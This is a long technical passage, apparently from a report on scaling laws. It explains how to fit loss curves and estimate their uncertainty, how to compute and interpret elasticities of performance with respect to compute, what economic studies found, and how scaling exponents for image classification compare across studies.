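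Once α and β are fixed, the equation is linear in E, A and B, so their remedy finds those three constants exactly by ordinary least squares and searches only over the two exponents. In the same simulation, this reduced the ratio of sharpest to flattest curvature to about 11. They also ran 9,216 noisy simulations per method, with a deliberately awkward design. The largest error in the exponent for model size was 296% when the optimiser had a single random start, 44% with Hoffmann and colleagues' procedure and 34% with the new method.

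The new method requires squared errors on the loss itself, so it lacks the Huber penalty's protection against failed runs. Czech and colleagues removed outliers before most of their fits to real data. They found no strong evidence in six real experiments that noise varies with the compute budget, which supports giving every run equal weight. Mlodozeniec and Frei report an informal observation that penalties on the logarithm of loss extrapolate better, but they consider the best choice an open question.

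Mlodozeniec and Frei's own method can prove that a fit is close to the best possible. They rewrite the equation so that increasing a constant never lowers a predicted loss. If each constant is limited to a range, which together form a "box", setting all the constants to their lowest values and then to their highest gives bounds on every prediction. When a run's observed loss lies outside those bounds, every curve in the box misses it by at least the distance to the nearer bound. Combining these distances across runs gives a lower bound on the fitting loss for the box. The software discards boxes that cannot beat the best fit so far, splits the others and repeats.

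A similar search finds the highest and lowest predictions among all near-optimal fits. In the synthetic example, with three constants, finding each end of the range took less than a minute. With five constants and a tight tolerance, the search needed more compute than was available, so the reported ranges for the real data come from an ordinary search and could be too narrow.

### What an interval covers

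Researchers usually estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. Besiroglu and colleagues drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, refitted the equation, and did this 4,000 times. The spread of the results gives the standard errors. When there are few runs, a random draw can easily omit the largest one, which often matters most. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) uses a variant, the wild bootstrap, that keeps every run. It randomly flips the sign of each run's distance from the fitted curve, adds the result back to the curve and refits.

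Standard errors of 0.02 in both α and β imply a standard error of at most about 0.01 in γ, so the replication's 95% interval for γ is roughly 0.16 to 0.20. With the floor held fixed, an error of 0.01 in γ changes the predicted reducible loss by 2.3% for every factor of ten beyond the data, or about 15% over six factors of ten. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) also notes that forecast error grows with distance from the data, and that estimating the floor adds uncertainty tied to the slope. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the replication predicts a reducible loss of only 0.042, not much more than the standard error of the floor (0.03).

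A bootstrap does not account for errors in the equation, the choice of runs or the inputs. Restoring the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded raises the floor from 1.82 to 1.89, β from 0.37 to 0.45 and γ from 0.178 to about 0.196. Those five runs are 2% of the data, and including them moves γ by nearly twice its maximum standard error.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper do not match the models' stated dimensions. Counts calculated with a standard formula differed from the published ones for all 50 models, by 7.4% on average and 15.2% at most. The fitted constants were nearly the same with either set of counts, and the best ratio stayed at about 20 tokens per parameter.

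Schaeffer and colleagues then introduced larger errors on purpose. Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor changed A but did not change the exponents. Adding a constant to every count was much more damaging, because it barely changes a large model's count but can nearly double a small one's. As the constant went from about −40 million to +40 million parameters, α rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and the floor from 1.57 to 1.90. With β at 0.366, that would move γ from 0.13 to 0.21. They conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla, which seems fair for the ratio of tokens to parameters. The exponent for loss is more sensitive to an added constant, and leaving out vocabulary parameters produces this kind of error.

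### Testing on larger models

The most convincing check is to fit the curve without the largest runs and then predict them. Holding out runs at random is much easier to pass, because most of them will have neighbours on both sides. *Practical Scaling Laws* held out roughly the top 10% of runs by compute in several published experiments and refitted the two-variable form to the rest. The typical errors (root mean square, median over 200 bootstrap refits) were:

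| Runs | Error in predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Farseer, a large open set of language models | 2.2% |
| Chinchilla | 2.3% |
| Models trained on up to 640 tokens per parameter | 3.7% |
| Models trained on repeated data | about 9% |
| Porian and colleagues' models | about 10% |

An error of 2.3% on a loss of 2.2 is about 0.05, nearly three times the gap between the two Chinchilla fits at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, the largest isoFLOP budget. A fit can therefore score well on a test like this even if its floor and exponent are wrong.

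The equation treats repeated tokens as equal to new ones and puts no upper limit on the loss. It also cannot describe a model so large for its dataset that it memorises the text and gets worse at predicting new text. *Practical Scaling Laws* proposes an equation with eight constants that covers these cases. It had the lowest error in 16 of 18 held-out tests, and the best competing equation's error was typically 1.5 times as large.

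*Skaling* (2026) makes a smaller change, raising the sum of the parameter and data terms to a further power. If that power is k, the compute exponent becomes kαβ/(α+β). On the Farseer runs, the two forms had similar R² values, 0.995 for the standard form and 0.998 for the new one, but the standard form's error was about three times the new form's on models larger than any used in the fit. On the runs furthest from those used in the fit, the two forms had nearly equal errors when fitted to the full grid, but the standard form's error was about six times the new form's when both were fitted to a sparser, L-shaped set of runs.

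In forecasting, how far the test extends beyond the fitted runs matters as much as how accurate the prediction is. If the largest held-out run used ten times the compute of the runs in the fit, a good prediction is weak evidence about a model a thousand times larger. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* also recommends repeating runs with different random seeds and checking whether the errors drift in one direction as compute grows. A steady drift suggests that the slope or floor is changing, or that the curve has a bend that none of the three standard forms can fit.

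## Computing the elasticity of performance with respect to compute

An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity for a one percent change in another. Economists use it to measure, for instance, how far demand falls when a price rises. For a performance metric y and training compute C, it is

ε = d ln y / d ln C = (C/y) × dy/dC

### Elasticity with and without a floor

For a pure power law, the elasticity is the slope of the log-log line, −γ, at every level of compute. A floor changes this. Differentiating L = E + KC^(−γ) and multiplying by C gives −γKC^(−γ), which equals −γ(L − E). Dividing by L then gives

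ε = −γ(L − E)/L

The elasticity of total loss is therefore −γ times the share of the loss that is still reducible. That share shrinks as compute grows, so the elasticity approaches zero even though γ never changes. The corrected Chinchilla constants from Besiroglu and colleagues (E = 1.817, γ = 0.178) give these values:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Reducible share | Elasticity of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
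| 10¹⁹ | 2.927 | 38% | −0.068 |
| 10²¹ | 2.306 | 21% | −0.038 |
| 10²³ | 2.032 | 11% | −0.019 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.912 | 4.9% | −0.009 |
| 10²⁷ | 1.859 | 2.2% | −0.004 |

One forecaster who quotes 0.178 and another who quotes 0.004 could be describing the same curve.

With two runs but no fitted curve, an analyst can use ln(y₂/y₁) / ln(C₂/C₁), which gives the average elasticity between the two compute levels. *Inference Compute-Optimal Video Vision Language Models* (2025) takes a similar approach to a problem with no exact formula, and reports that the step size significantly affects the answer. Step size matters here too, because the elasticity is −0.019 at 10²³ FLOP and −0.013 at 10²⁴, while the two-point formula gives −0.016.

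An elasticity at a single point is reliable only for small changes in compute. Ten times as much compute is a 900% increase, and multiplying 900% by the elasticity of 0.019 gives an estimated 17% fall in loss, but the fall on the fitted curve is 3.6%.

### From error to accuracy

When error falls by a percentage point, accuracy rises by a percentage point, but these are different percentages of the starting values. The elasticities are related by

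ε(accuracy) = −ε(error) × error/accuracy

Suppose error follows a power law with an exponent of 0.10. The last column shows the elasticity of the odds of a right answer (accuracy divided by error), which is −ε(error)/accuracy.

| Error | Accuracy | Elasticity of error | Elasticity of accuracy | Elasticity of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 50% | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
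| 10% | 90% | −0.10 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 2% | 98% | −0.10 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

The benefit of compute looks about 200 times smaller in the last row than in the first when measured by accuracy, but unchanged when measured by error. If accuracy barely responds to compute, that may only be because it was already high.

### How much compute halves the metric

Exponents are hard to picture, so it helps to convert them into the multiple of compute that halves the metric. If M^(−γ) = 1/2, then

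M = 2^(1/γ)

With an exponent of 0.05, doubling performance takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.18, it takes about 47 times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, the first increase takes 8.6 years and the second 2.4.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) argues that scaling is extraordinarily inefficient because halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. If accuracy is defined as the reciprocal of loss, the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy, and computer scientists would rarely call such a problem tractable.

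When the exponent is small, a slight error in it greatly changes the estimate of how many times more compute is needed to halve the loss. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of 0.050 directly, which gives a multiple of about 1,050,000. They also derived an exponent of 0.052 by combining their exponents for model size, batch size and number of training steps. This gives a multiple of about 615,000, which is 41% lower.

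The million-fold and 50-fold increases in compute also halve different quantities, since the exponent of 0.05 applies to total loss and 0.18 applies only to the reducible part. If total loss cannot fall below 1.82, no amount of extra compute can halve it for a model whose loss is already below 3.63.

### Ten times more compute, worked through

Take Chinchilla's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP as the starting point and assume that the developer splits compute optimally. With the same constants and K = 2,709, the reducible loss is

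2,709 × (5.76 × 10²³)^(−0.178) ≈ 0.157

Ten times as much compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.178), or 0.663. (The exponent is rounded here; reproducing 0.663 requires more decimal places.) Adding back the irreducible loss gives the total loss, which can then be converted to perplexity.

| | 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.76 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 0.157 | 0.104 | −34% |
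| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.921 | −2.7% |
| Perplexity | 7.20 | 6.83 | −5.2% |

All three percentages describe the same improvement, so a press release and a sceptical blog post could each pick one and be accurate.

The calculation also works in reverse, to find how much compute a given improvement requires. Lowering the loss by 0.05 takes 1.8 times as much compute at 10²¹ FLOP, 8.6 times as much at Chinchilla's budget and 68 times as much at 10²⁵. For this reason, *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) converts losses into compute ratios, which are easier to interpret than gaps of a few hundredths of a nat. The ratio is how long a baseline model had to train to reach the same loss, divided by the length of the baseline's full run. A ratio of 0.5 means that the model's loss only matches the baseline's loss halfway through training.

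### A three-year forecast with its uncertainty

Adding a growth rate for compute turns the curve into a forecast. If the loss is L₀ today and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the loss after t years is

L = E + (L₀ − E) g^(−γt)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the reducible loss falls by 25% annually. Over three years, compute grows by a factor of 125 and the total loss falls from 1.974 to 1.884, or by 4.6%.

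To estimate the forecast's uncertainty, we can calculate how far the forecast moves when each input changes by one standard error, treating the starting loss L₀ as known. Raising the floor E raises the forecast by 1 − 125^(−γ), or 58%, of the increase. Raising the exponent γ lowers the forecast by the change in γ times (L₀ − E) × 125^(−γ) × ln 125. Epoch AI's 90% interval for annual growth in compute, fourfold to sixfold, implies a standard error of about 0.12 in the logarithm of the annual rate.

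| Input | Standard error | Effect on forecast loss |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 0.03 | 0.017 |
| Exponent γ | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| Compute growth | 0.12 a year (log scale) | 0.004 |

If the errors are independent, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 0.018. The 90% interval for the loss is then roughly 1.85 to 1.91, a fall of 3% to 6%. In practice, fits with a higher floor tend to have a larger exponent, so the two errors partly cancel. If they were perfectly correlated, the combined standard error would fall to 0.015.

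Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the floor. The interval is too narrow, because two other fits give forecasts outside it. Refitting with the five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues excluded moves the forecast to 1.92, and the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues originally published give 1.83 from the same starting loss. The forecast also assumes that training methods don't improve.

Forecasters with several uncertain inputs usually run simulations. Epoch AI did this in a 2023 model for predicting when AI might transform the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. It repeated the calculation many times, drawing the Chinchilla constants and the growth in spending, chip performance and algorithms from probability distributions. The parameter exponent (mean 0.34) and the data exponent (mean 0.28) had normal distributions, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the two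 are drawn independently, the compute exponent has a mean of 0.154 and a standard deviation of about 0.018. Halving the reducible loss then takes 57 times as much compute if the compute exponent is one standard deviation above its mean, and 167 times as much if it is one below. The middle 80% of the simulated arrival dates ran from 2025 to 2084, and Epoch AI warned that the output was not its overall view.

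### What economists do with compute elasticities

Economists treat compute as capital, like a factory or a microscope, and ask how much research it yields in combination with labour. Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, fitted an equation of this kind to published image classifiers and object detectors:

progress = A^(θ−1) × S^h × C^c

Here A is the existing stock of knowledge, θ controls how much that stock helps or hinders new discoveries, S is the skill of the research team, and h and c are elasticities. S is measured with a neural network trained to predict the citations and journal quality of 49,251 papers from their authors' track records.

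Progress here means the rise in log-odds over the baseline models that researchers were using for comparison at the time. The exponent c is therefore an elasticity of the rate of progress and isn't directly comparable with the γ of a loss curve.

Across both tasks, the estimates of c ranged from 0.145 to 0.176. In a competitive market, a research firm that maximises its profits would spend a share c/(c + h) of its budget on compute. Estimates of this share range from 29% to 44%, whereas capital accounts for between 3% and 20% of research spending in most American science and engineering fields. The profit-maximising share for compute would be lower if scientists and computers replace each other less easily than the equation assumes, but a test supported the equation's assumption.

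The elasticity matters for economic growth because firms can accumulate capital much faster than a country can accumulate scientists. In the growth model that Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson use, the stock of ideas grows in the long run at

n(c + h)/(1 − c − θ)

where n is population growth. A larger c raises the top of the fraction and lowers the bottom. With their values of θ = 1/2 and h = 2/5, raising c from 0.05 to 0.20 doubles the growth rate. Their own estimate is that productivity growth would rise to between 2.1% and 2.4% a year if deep learning spread throughout research, compared with an American average of 1.2% since 1948. That is a lot to conclude from two computer vision benchmarks with plentiful labelled data, as they partly acknowledge.

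A more direct approach is to give workers different models and time them. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) had 300 professional translators complete 1,800 tasks, using one of 13 language models or none. For each tenfold increase in a model's training compute, translators took 12.3% less time per task and earned 16.1% more per minute. These correspond to elasticities of about −0.06 and 0.06, close in size to Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for loss. Slower translators gained about four times as much as faster ones.

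A second trial (Merali, 2025) covered over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. A tenfold increase in training compute was associated with about 6% less time on tasks, but the estimate was too noisy to rule out no effect (p ≈ 0.31). Both trials used older and newer models, so some of the apparent benefit of compute may come from the newer models' better methods.

Merali then estimated that AI would raise productivity across the American economy by about 20% over a decade. This figure is the product of the share of tasks exposed to AI (19.9%), labour's share of costs (57%) and an average productivity gain on those tasks (175%). The 175% combines the 81% gain measured in the trial with five more years of progress, in which the time per task falls by 8% a year. With the measured gain alone, the estimate would be about 9%. Merali derived the 8% from the models' release dates, not from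 the noisy compute estimate, so the forecast depends on total progress continuing and is weak evidence about the effect of compute alone.

### Small changes in loss, large changes in usefulness

A 2.7% fall in loss for ten times the money could still be worthwhile, because a small fall in loss could produce a large gain in value. Forethought makes this point against its own pessimistic reading of the exponents, noting that financial returns might grow much faster than technical measures of quality. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* also suggests that small reductions in loss could be disproportionately valuable, because of the last few tokens that a model still gets wrong.

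Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, describe one way this could happen. Suppose that a task consists of many steps, that the model gets each one right with probability p, and that any mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with overall success rate s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

With s at 50%, a model that is 99% accurate on each step can complete about 69 steps. At 99.5% accuracy it can complete about 138, and at 99.9% about 693, so a gain of 0.9 percentage points makes the feasible task ten times longer.

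Some of this comes from the difference between accuracy and error. When the accuracy per step, p, is close to 1, the task length H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error per step, so halving the error doubles the length. If the error per step has an elasticity of −0.10, accuracy at 99% has an elasticity of only 0.001, but task length has an elasticity of 0.10. Compounding over steps therefore gives task length an elasticity about a hundred times that of accuracy, but equal in size to that of error.

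Real models also violate the assumptions. Sinha and colleagues asked models to look up numbers in a list and keep a running total. Nearly all got the first step right, and larger models stayed accurate for more turns. But the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the best model tested without written reasoning, fell below 50% within 15 turns. Models without written reasoning also became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier mistakes.

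The objection is fair, but anyone who believes that usefulness grows faster than loss falls still has to choose a measure of usefulness and estimate its elasticity. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did so for the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. They compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and estimated an elasticity of 0.454. Ten times as much compute would then make the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling it would take 4.6 times as much compute.

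Under OpenAI's spending projections, which slow after about 2028, the model's forecast for when month-long tasks become feasible moves from 2029 to 2033. The forecast is based on the assumption that progress in algorithms depends on compute for experiments, so a slowdown in compute growth also slows algorithmic progress. Two model families are limited evidence, and the data weakly suggest that the elasticity declines at larger scales. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues from the recent acceleration that capability depends less on compute than people had believed, because reinforcement learning produced large gains with a small fraction of total training compute.

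Even an elasticity of 0.454 doesn't show that scaling is worth its cost. At that elasticity, value would have to grow at least as fast as task length to the power of 2.2 to keep up with training compute. A participant in *The scaling series discussion thread with Toby Ord* points out that if human wages per hour are constant, a task twice as long is worth twice as much, though they find this too simple.

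Measures of usefulness can also disagree with each other. When Merali had experts grade the models' unaided answers to analytical tasks, each tenfold increase in compute added 0.51 points on a seven-point scale. When people did the same tasks with the models' help, their grades stayed at about 4.35 regardless of the model, and people using the strongest models produced worse work than those models did alone. METR (2026) notes that its time-horizon tasks are all self-contained, while most human projects that last months require collaboration, and that none of its tasks involve the AI going back and forth with a person.

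## What experiments on image classification found

Published scaling exponents for ImageNet error range from below 0.1 to almost 0.5. At the low end, halving the error takes thousands of times as much compute, while at the high end it takes about four times as much data. Much of this spread comes from what each study varied, how it scored the models, and how close those models were to the best possible score.

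### Growing the dataset

In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained ResNets, the standard convolutional networks of the time, on random subsets of ImageNet with between 1 and 800 images per class. For each subset they searched for the network size with the lowest validation loss, trying networks with 89,000 to 121 million parameters. With fewer than about 25 images per class, the networks did little better than guessing. Beyond that, every metric followed a power law in the number of images, with an exponent of 0.309 for top-1 error, 0.35 for cross-entropy and 0.488 for top-5 error. Halving top-1 error therefore took 9.4 times as much data, and halving top-5 error took 4.1 times as much.

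These exponents are for data, but they can be roughly converted to compute. The best network size, in parameters, grew as D^0.573, where D is the number of images. If operations per image are proportional to parameters, and every network makes the same number of passes through its data, compute grows as D^1.573. The exponent of top-1 error with respect to compute is then 0.309/1.573, or about 0.20, and halving the error takes about 34 times as much compute. Neither assumption is exact, and the power law covers only a 32-fold range of data, so 34 is at best an order-of-magnitude estimate.

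In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (2017), Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues at Google used a much larger dataset, JFT-300M, an internal collection of 300 million images with automatically generated labels, about 20% of which were wrong. They trained a 101-layer ResNet on JFT-300M for two months with 50 GPUs, then fine-tuned it on ImageNet. Its top-1 accuracy was 79.2%, compared with 77.5% for the same network trained on ImageNet alone.

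Going by the number of training steps, the JFT network processed eight times as many images as the other network, but its error was only 7.6% lower. A power law through these two points has an exponent of about 0.04, so halving the error would take 100 million times as much compute. But the network stayed the same size, and training stopped after 4 of the 10 planned passes through the data. On object detection, a related task, a 152-layer network gained 3 points from the extra data and a 50-layer one gained 1.87, so a larger network would probably have gained more on ImageNet too.

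The paper is best known for its conclusion that performance rises with the logarithm of the amount of data, which comes from the object detection experiments. According to *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a 2018 study that pretrained networks on Instagram photographs found the same pattern. Hestness and colleagues thought the conclusion curious because they had found power laws, but the two forms are hard to tell apart over a short range. If error follows a power law with exponent γ, doubling the data raises accuracy by the current error times (1 − 2^(−γ)). As long as the error has not changed much, each doubling adds nearly the same number of percentage points, as it would on a logarithmic curve.

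### Generative models that learn to classify

In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) trained models to predict a picture one colour value at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. The training data was about 100 million web images, shrunk to 8×8, 16×16 or 32×32 pixels. As compute increased, the loss fell towards a floor, and the reducible loss (the part above the floor) followed a power law with exponents of 0.19, 0.16 and 0.10 respectively. Halving the reducible loss therefore took about 38 times as much compute at 8×8 and 1,000 times as much at 32×32.

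For 32×32 images, the fitted curve is

L = 2.21 + (C / 3.6 × 10⁻⁹)^(−0.10)

with C in petaflop-days (one petaflop-day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP). At one petaflop-day, only 0.14 of the total loss of 2.35 is reducible, and ten times as much compute lowers the total by little more than 1%. Anyone watching this loss would conclude that scaling had nearly run its course.

The team then replaced each model's output layer with a classifier and fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet images of the same size. Classification loss and error both followed a pure power law in the number of parameters. The trend continued well beyond 10 million parameters, where the generative loss was already close to its floor, and well beyond the size at which networks without pretraining began to overfit. The last small reductions in generative loss evidently reflected much of the learning that is useful for classification.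 Because the classification trend is plotted against model size, it can't be converted directly into a trend in compute.

### Error that levels off at both ends

*Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021) contains the most detailed compute curve for image classification. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The team trained models of 5 million to almost 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images from JFT-3B, a larger successor to JFT-300M. Compute ranged from less than one day on a single core of a TPUv3, a Google chip, to more than 10,000 core-days. They trained each model in one long run and branched off short phases in which the learning rate fell to zero, which gave them finished models for several training lengths from the same run.

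They scored the models in two ways: after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet, and with a linear classifier trained on ten labelled images per class. The best results at each level of compute followed a power law for a little over two orders of magnitude and flattened at both ends. They described this with a "double-saturating" power law,

E = a(C + d)^(−b) + c

where E is the error rate. The constant c is a floor that no amount of compute removes. The constant d matters only when compute is very small, and it keeps the predicted error finite as C approaches zero, since even a model that always guesses the same class is sometimes right.

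The published results show both bends. In the table below, compute is three times the operations in a forward pass, multiplied by the number of images processed. All the models trained on the full 3 billion images. The letter in each model's name indicates its size, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Ten-shot error | Log-log slope since previous row |
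|---|---|---|---|
| s/28 | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 81.1% | |
| S/32 | 1.7 × 10¹⁸ | 60.4% | −0.13 |
| B/32 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 43.6% | −0.16 |
| B/16 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 27.6% | −0.18 |
| g/14 | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 18.7% | −0.14 |
| G/14 | 5.9 × 10²² | 15.1% | −0.07 |

In the middle of the range, from S/32 to B/16, the exponent is about 0.17, so halving the error takes about 60 times as much compute. At the top, the exponent is 0.07, and halving the error would take 25,000 times as much compute, if it were possible at all. Subtracting a floor of 13% from every error rate changes these two exponents to 0.35 and 0.32, so halving the remaining error takes only about eight times as much compute.

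The choice matters for forecasts. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 16,000 times that of G/14. Extending the slope of −0.07 that far gives a ten-shot error of 7.8%, while the curve with a 13% floor gives 13.1%. The floor seems more believable because it is close to the 12% of ImageNet labels that Volkov and colleagues judged incorrect, and a classifier that sees ten examples per class has little chance to learn the annotators' mistakes. But there was only one G/14 run, and it went through its data almost seven times, so some of the flattening could come from repeated images or imperfect tuning.

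Fine-tuned models can learn those mistakes, which also affects their scores. G/14 reached 90.45% after fine-tuning, a record at the time, compared with 88.55% for H/14, an earlier vision transformer. G/14's error rate was therefore 17% lower than H/14's on the original labels, but only 1% lower under ReaL accuracy, which accepts any valid label.

The benefit of extra compute also depends on the sizes of the dataset and the model. When Zhai and colleagues trained L/16, a model with 303 million parameters, on 30 million images, training for 4 million steps instead of 400,000 raised its ten-shot error from 27.8% to 32.8%. On 3 billion images, the same extra training lowered the error from 23.2% to 18.5%. The tiny model Ti/16 was limited by its size rather than by data. After 4 million steps, its error was about 48% on either dataset.

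### The same networks on different data

Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning*, measured the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP-type models, which learn to match images with captions. OpenAI had trained the original CLIP models on a private set of 400 million image-caption pairs. Cherti and colleagues used LAION, a public collection gathered from the web, in sets of 80 million, 400 million and about 2 billion pairs. They trained five sizes of image network, with each run processing between 3 billion and 34 billion examples in total, but had the resources for only one setting for each of the two largest. They did a separate run for each training length, with its own learning rate schedule.

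They divided the compute range into bins, took the best model in each and fitted a pure power law to the error. The architectures were the same as OpenAI's and the training recipes were similar, yet the exponents differed:

| Test | Exponent, LAION data | Exponent, OpenAI's data |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| ImageNet variants with unfamiliar images | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Finding the right image on MS-COCO | 0.08 | 0.05 |
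| Finding the right image on Flickr30K | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Classification improved faster with extra compute when models were trained on OpenAI's data, while retrieval (finding the image that matches a caption) improved faster with LAION. On ImageNet, halving the error would take about 550 times as much compute with LAION and 76 times as much with OpenAI's data.

The team suggests that OpenAI's selection process may have favoured images resembling ImageNet, while LAION's creators kept the pairs scored as good matches by an existing CLIP model, which could favour retrieval. They have not tested this by varying how a dataset is put together. They did test batch size, the main difference between the two recipes, and found that it changed results by only 0.2% to 0.5%. The OpenAI line is based on only three models, because nobody outside OpenAI could train more on its private data. Its slope is therefore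 imprecise, and the gap between 0.11 and 0.16 is less certain than the reversal between the two kinds of task.

Hestness and colleagues had already suspected that the exponent depends on the problem and the data. In their language and speech experiments, better architectures lowered the error curve without changing its slope. If the same is true for images, forecasters should consider the source of the training data at least as carefully as the design of the network.

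### Pooling published models

Thompson and colleagues instead collected results from the literature. In the 2020 version of their paper, ImageNet error fell as the number of operations in one pass through the network rose, following a power law with an exponent of 0.11. Compute measured this way explained 43% of the variation between models. Operations per pass are a crude measure of training compute, because a network gets the same figure whether it is trained for a day or a week.

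For their 2022 update, Thompson and colleagues counted the operations used in all training, including any pretraining, for 80 models. The exponent fell to 0.082 and the share of variation explained rose to 71%. They estimated that halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much compute, with a 95% interval of about 1,500 to 17,500. The 2020 interval was far wider in relative terms, from about 130 to 15,000. They also fitted a line to the most efficient tenth of models and got almost the same exponent, 0.084.

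### The results side by side

The last column gives the multiple of data or compute that halves the metric.

| Study | What varied | Metric | Exponent | Multiple that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hestness and colleagues | Data only, with network size refitted | Top-1 error | 0.309 | 9.4 × data (very roughly 34 × compute) |
| Hestness and colleagues | Data only, with network size refitted | Top-5 error | 0.488 | 4.1 × data |
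| Sun and colleagues | Data only, one network size | Top-1 error | 0.04 (two models) | About 10⁸ × compute |
| Henighan and colleagues | Compute, 32×32 images | Reducible generative loss | 0.10 | 1,000 × compute |
| Zhai and colleagues | Compute, middle of range | Ten-shot error | 0.17 | 60 × compute |
| Zhai and colleagues | Compute, top of range | Ten-shot error | 0.07 | 25,000 × compute |
| Cherti and colleagues | Compute, LAION data | Zero-shot error | 0.11 | 550 × compute |
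| Cherti and colleagues | Compute, OpenAI's data | Zero-shot error | 0.16 | 76 × compute |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2020 | Published models, operations per pass | Top-1 error | 0.11 | 500 × compute |
| Thompson and colleagues, 2022 | Published models, all training operations | Top-1 error | 0.082 | 5,000 × compute |

The two rows for Zhai and colleagues are calculated from their published error rates and are not their fitted constants. Away from the performance ceiling, the compute sweeps give fairly consistent exponents for classification error, between 0.1 and 0.2. The pooled estimate from 2022 is lower than any of these.

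### Why pooled models and sweeps disagree

The pooled slope is flatter than those from the sweeps, although it should be steeper because it credits compute with some of the benefit of better methods. When Thompson and colleagues added a time trend to separate the effect of compute from that of better methods, the exponent for compute fell from 0.082 to 0.065, which widened the gap. Something else must therefore be making the pooled slope flatter.

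The paper's own explanation is that sweeps are misleading. Researchers often take a strong model and shrink it, and if the small versions are worse than they need to be, the slope looks steep. In the extreme, a model that became useless after losing a single operation would seem to scale very well. The paper's example is NASNet, a family of convolutional networks designed by an automated search. Its published versions imply that halving the error takes 2^5.3, or about 39, times as many operations per pass. Extrapolated to the size of one of the largest vision models, the NASNet line predicts an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points below the best that any model had achieved. EfficientNet, a family that stays near the best available accuracy at most sizes, has almost the same slope as the whole field.

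The argument about shrunken models is sound, and badly tuned small language models caused the same problem for Kaplan and colleagues. But the NASNet example doesn't prove it, because a family with good small models would also miss the extrapolated error of 6.85% if its error curve bent near the top of the compute range, as the vision transformers' curve did.

That bend probably explains much of the difference. The strongest published models are close to ImageNet's accuracy ceiling, where extra compute has little measurable effect, while the sweeps include many weak models with room to improve. The sweeps by Zhai and colleagues and by Cherti and colleagues also use few-shot and zero-shot error, which start higher than the error of models trained on all of ImageNet's labels.

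The fixed size of the training set is another likely cause. Sun and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that networks had become much larger since 2012 while the standard training set had stayed at about a million images. Much of the compute in the pooled models therefore went into larger networks and longer training on the same images. A good sweep increases data along with network size to avoid results like L/16's.

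Finally, errors in the pooled compute figures flatten the slope, and many of the models were not designed to get the most accuracy out of their compute. A sweep that keeps only the best model at each budget avoids the second problem.

A developer with a fixed training recipe who is choosing a compute budget should use a sweep, ideally one on similar data. The pooled slope reflects the field's poor decisions as well as its good ones, so it is a reasonable guide to the future only if the field continues to allocate compute in the same way.

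### How the cost forecasts fared

Thompson and colleagues used their pooled slopes to forecast what lower error rates would cost. The table gives their power-law forecasts, which were the more optimistic. They also reported forecasts in which compute grows exponentially with performance. In those, the cost of reaching 5% error was 10¹⁹ dollars in 2020 and 10¹⁴ dollars in 2022.

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
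|---|---|---|
| Best error at the time | 11.5% | 9.0% |
| Estimated compute and cost for that error | 10²³ FLOP, $1 million | 10²³ FLOP, $1 million |
| Forecast for 5% error | 10²⁸ FLOP, $100 billion | 10²⁶ FLOP, $1 billion |
| Forecast for 1% error | 10³⁷ FLOP, 10²⁰ dollars | 10³³ FLOP, 10¹⁶ dollars |

The forecast cost of reaching 5% error fell a hundredfold between the 2020 and 2022 versions of the paper, partly because the later forecast starts from a lower error rate at no extra estimated cost. Compute also rises less steeply with performance in the later forecast. Both forecasts match the paper's estimates from hardware use (chips × speed × time), in which compute rises with roughly the 14th power of performance in the 2020 version and the 10.8th power in the 2022 version.

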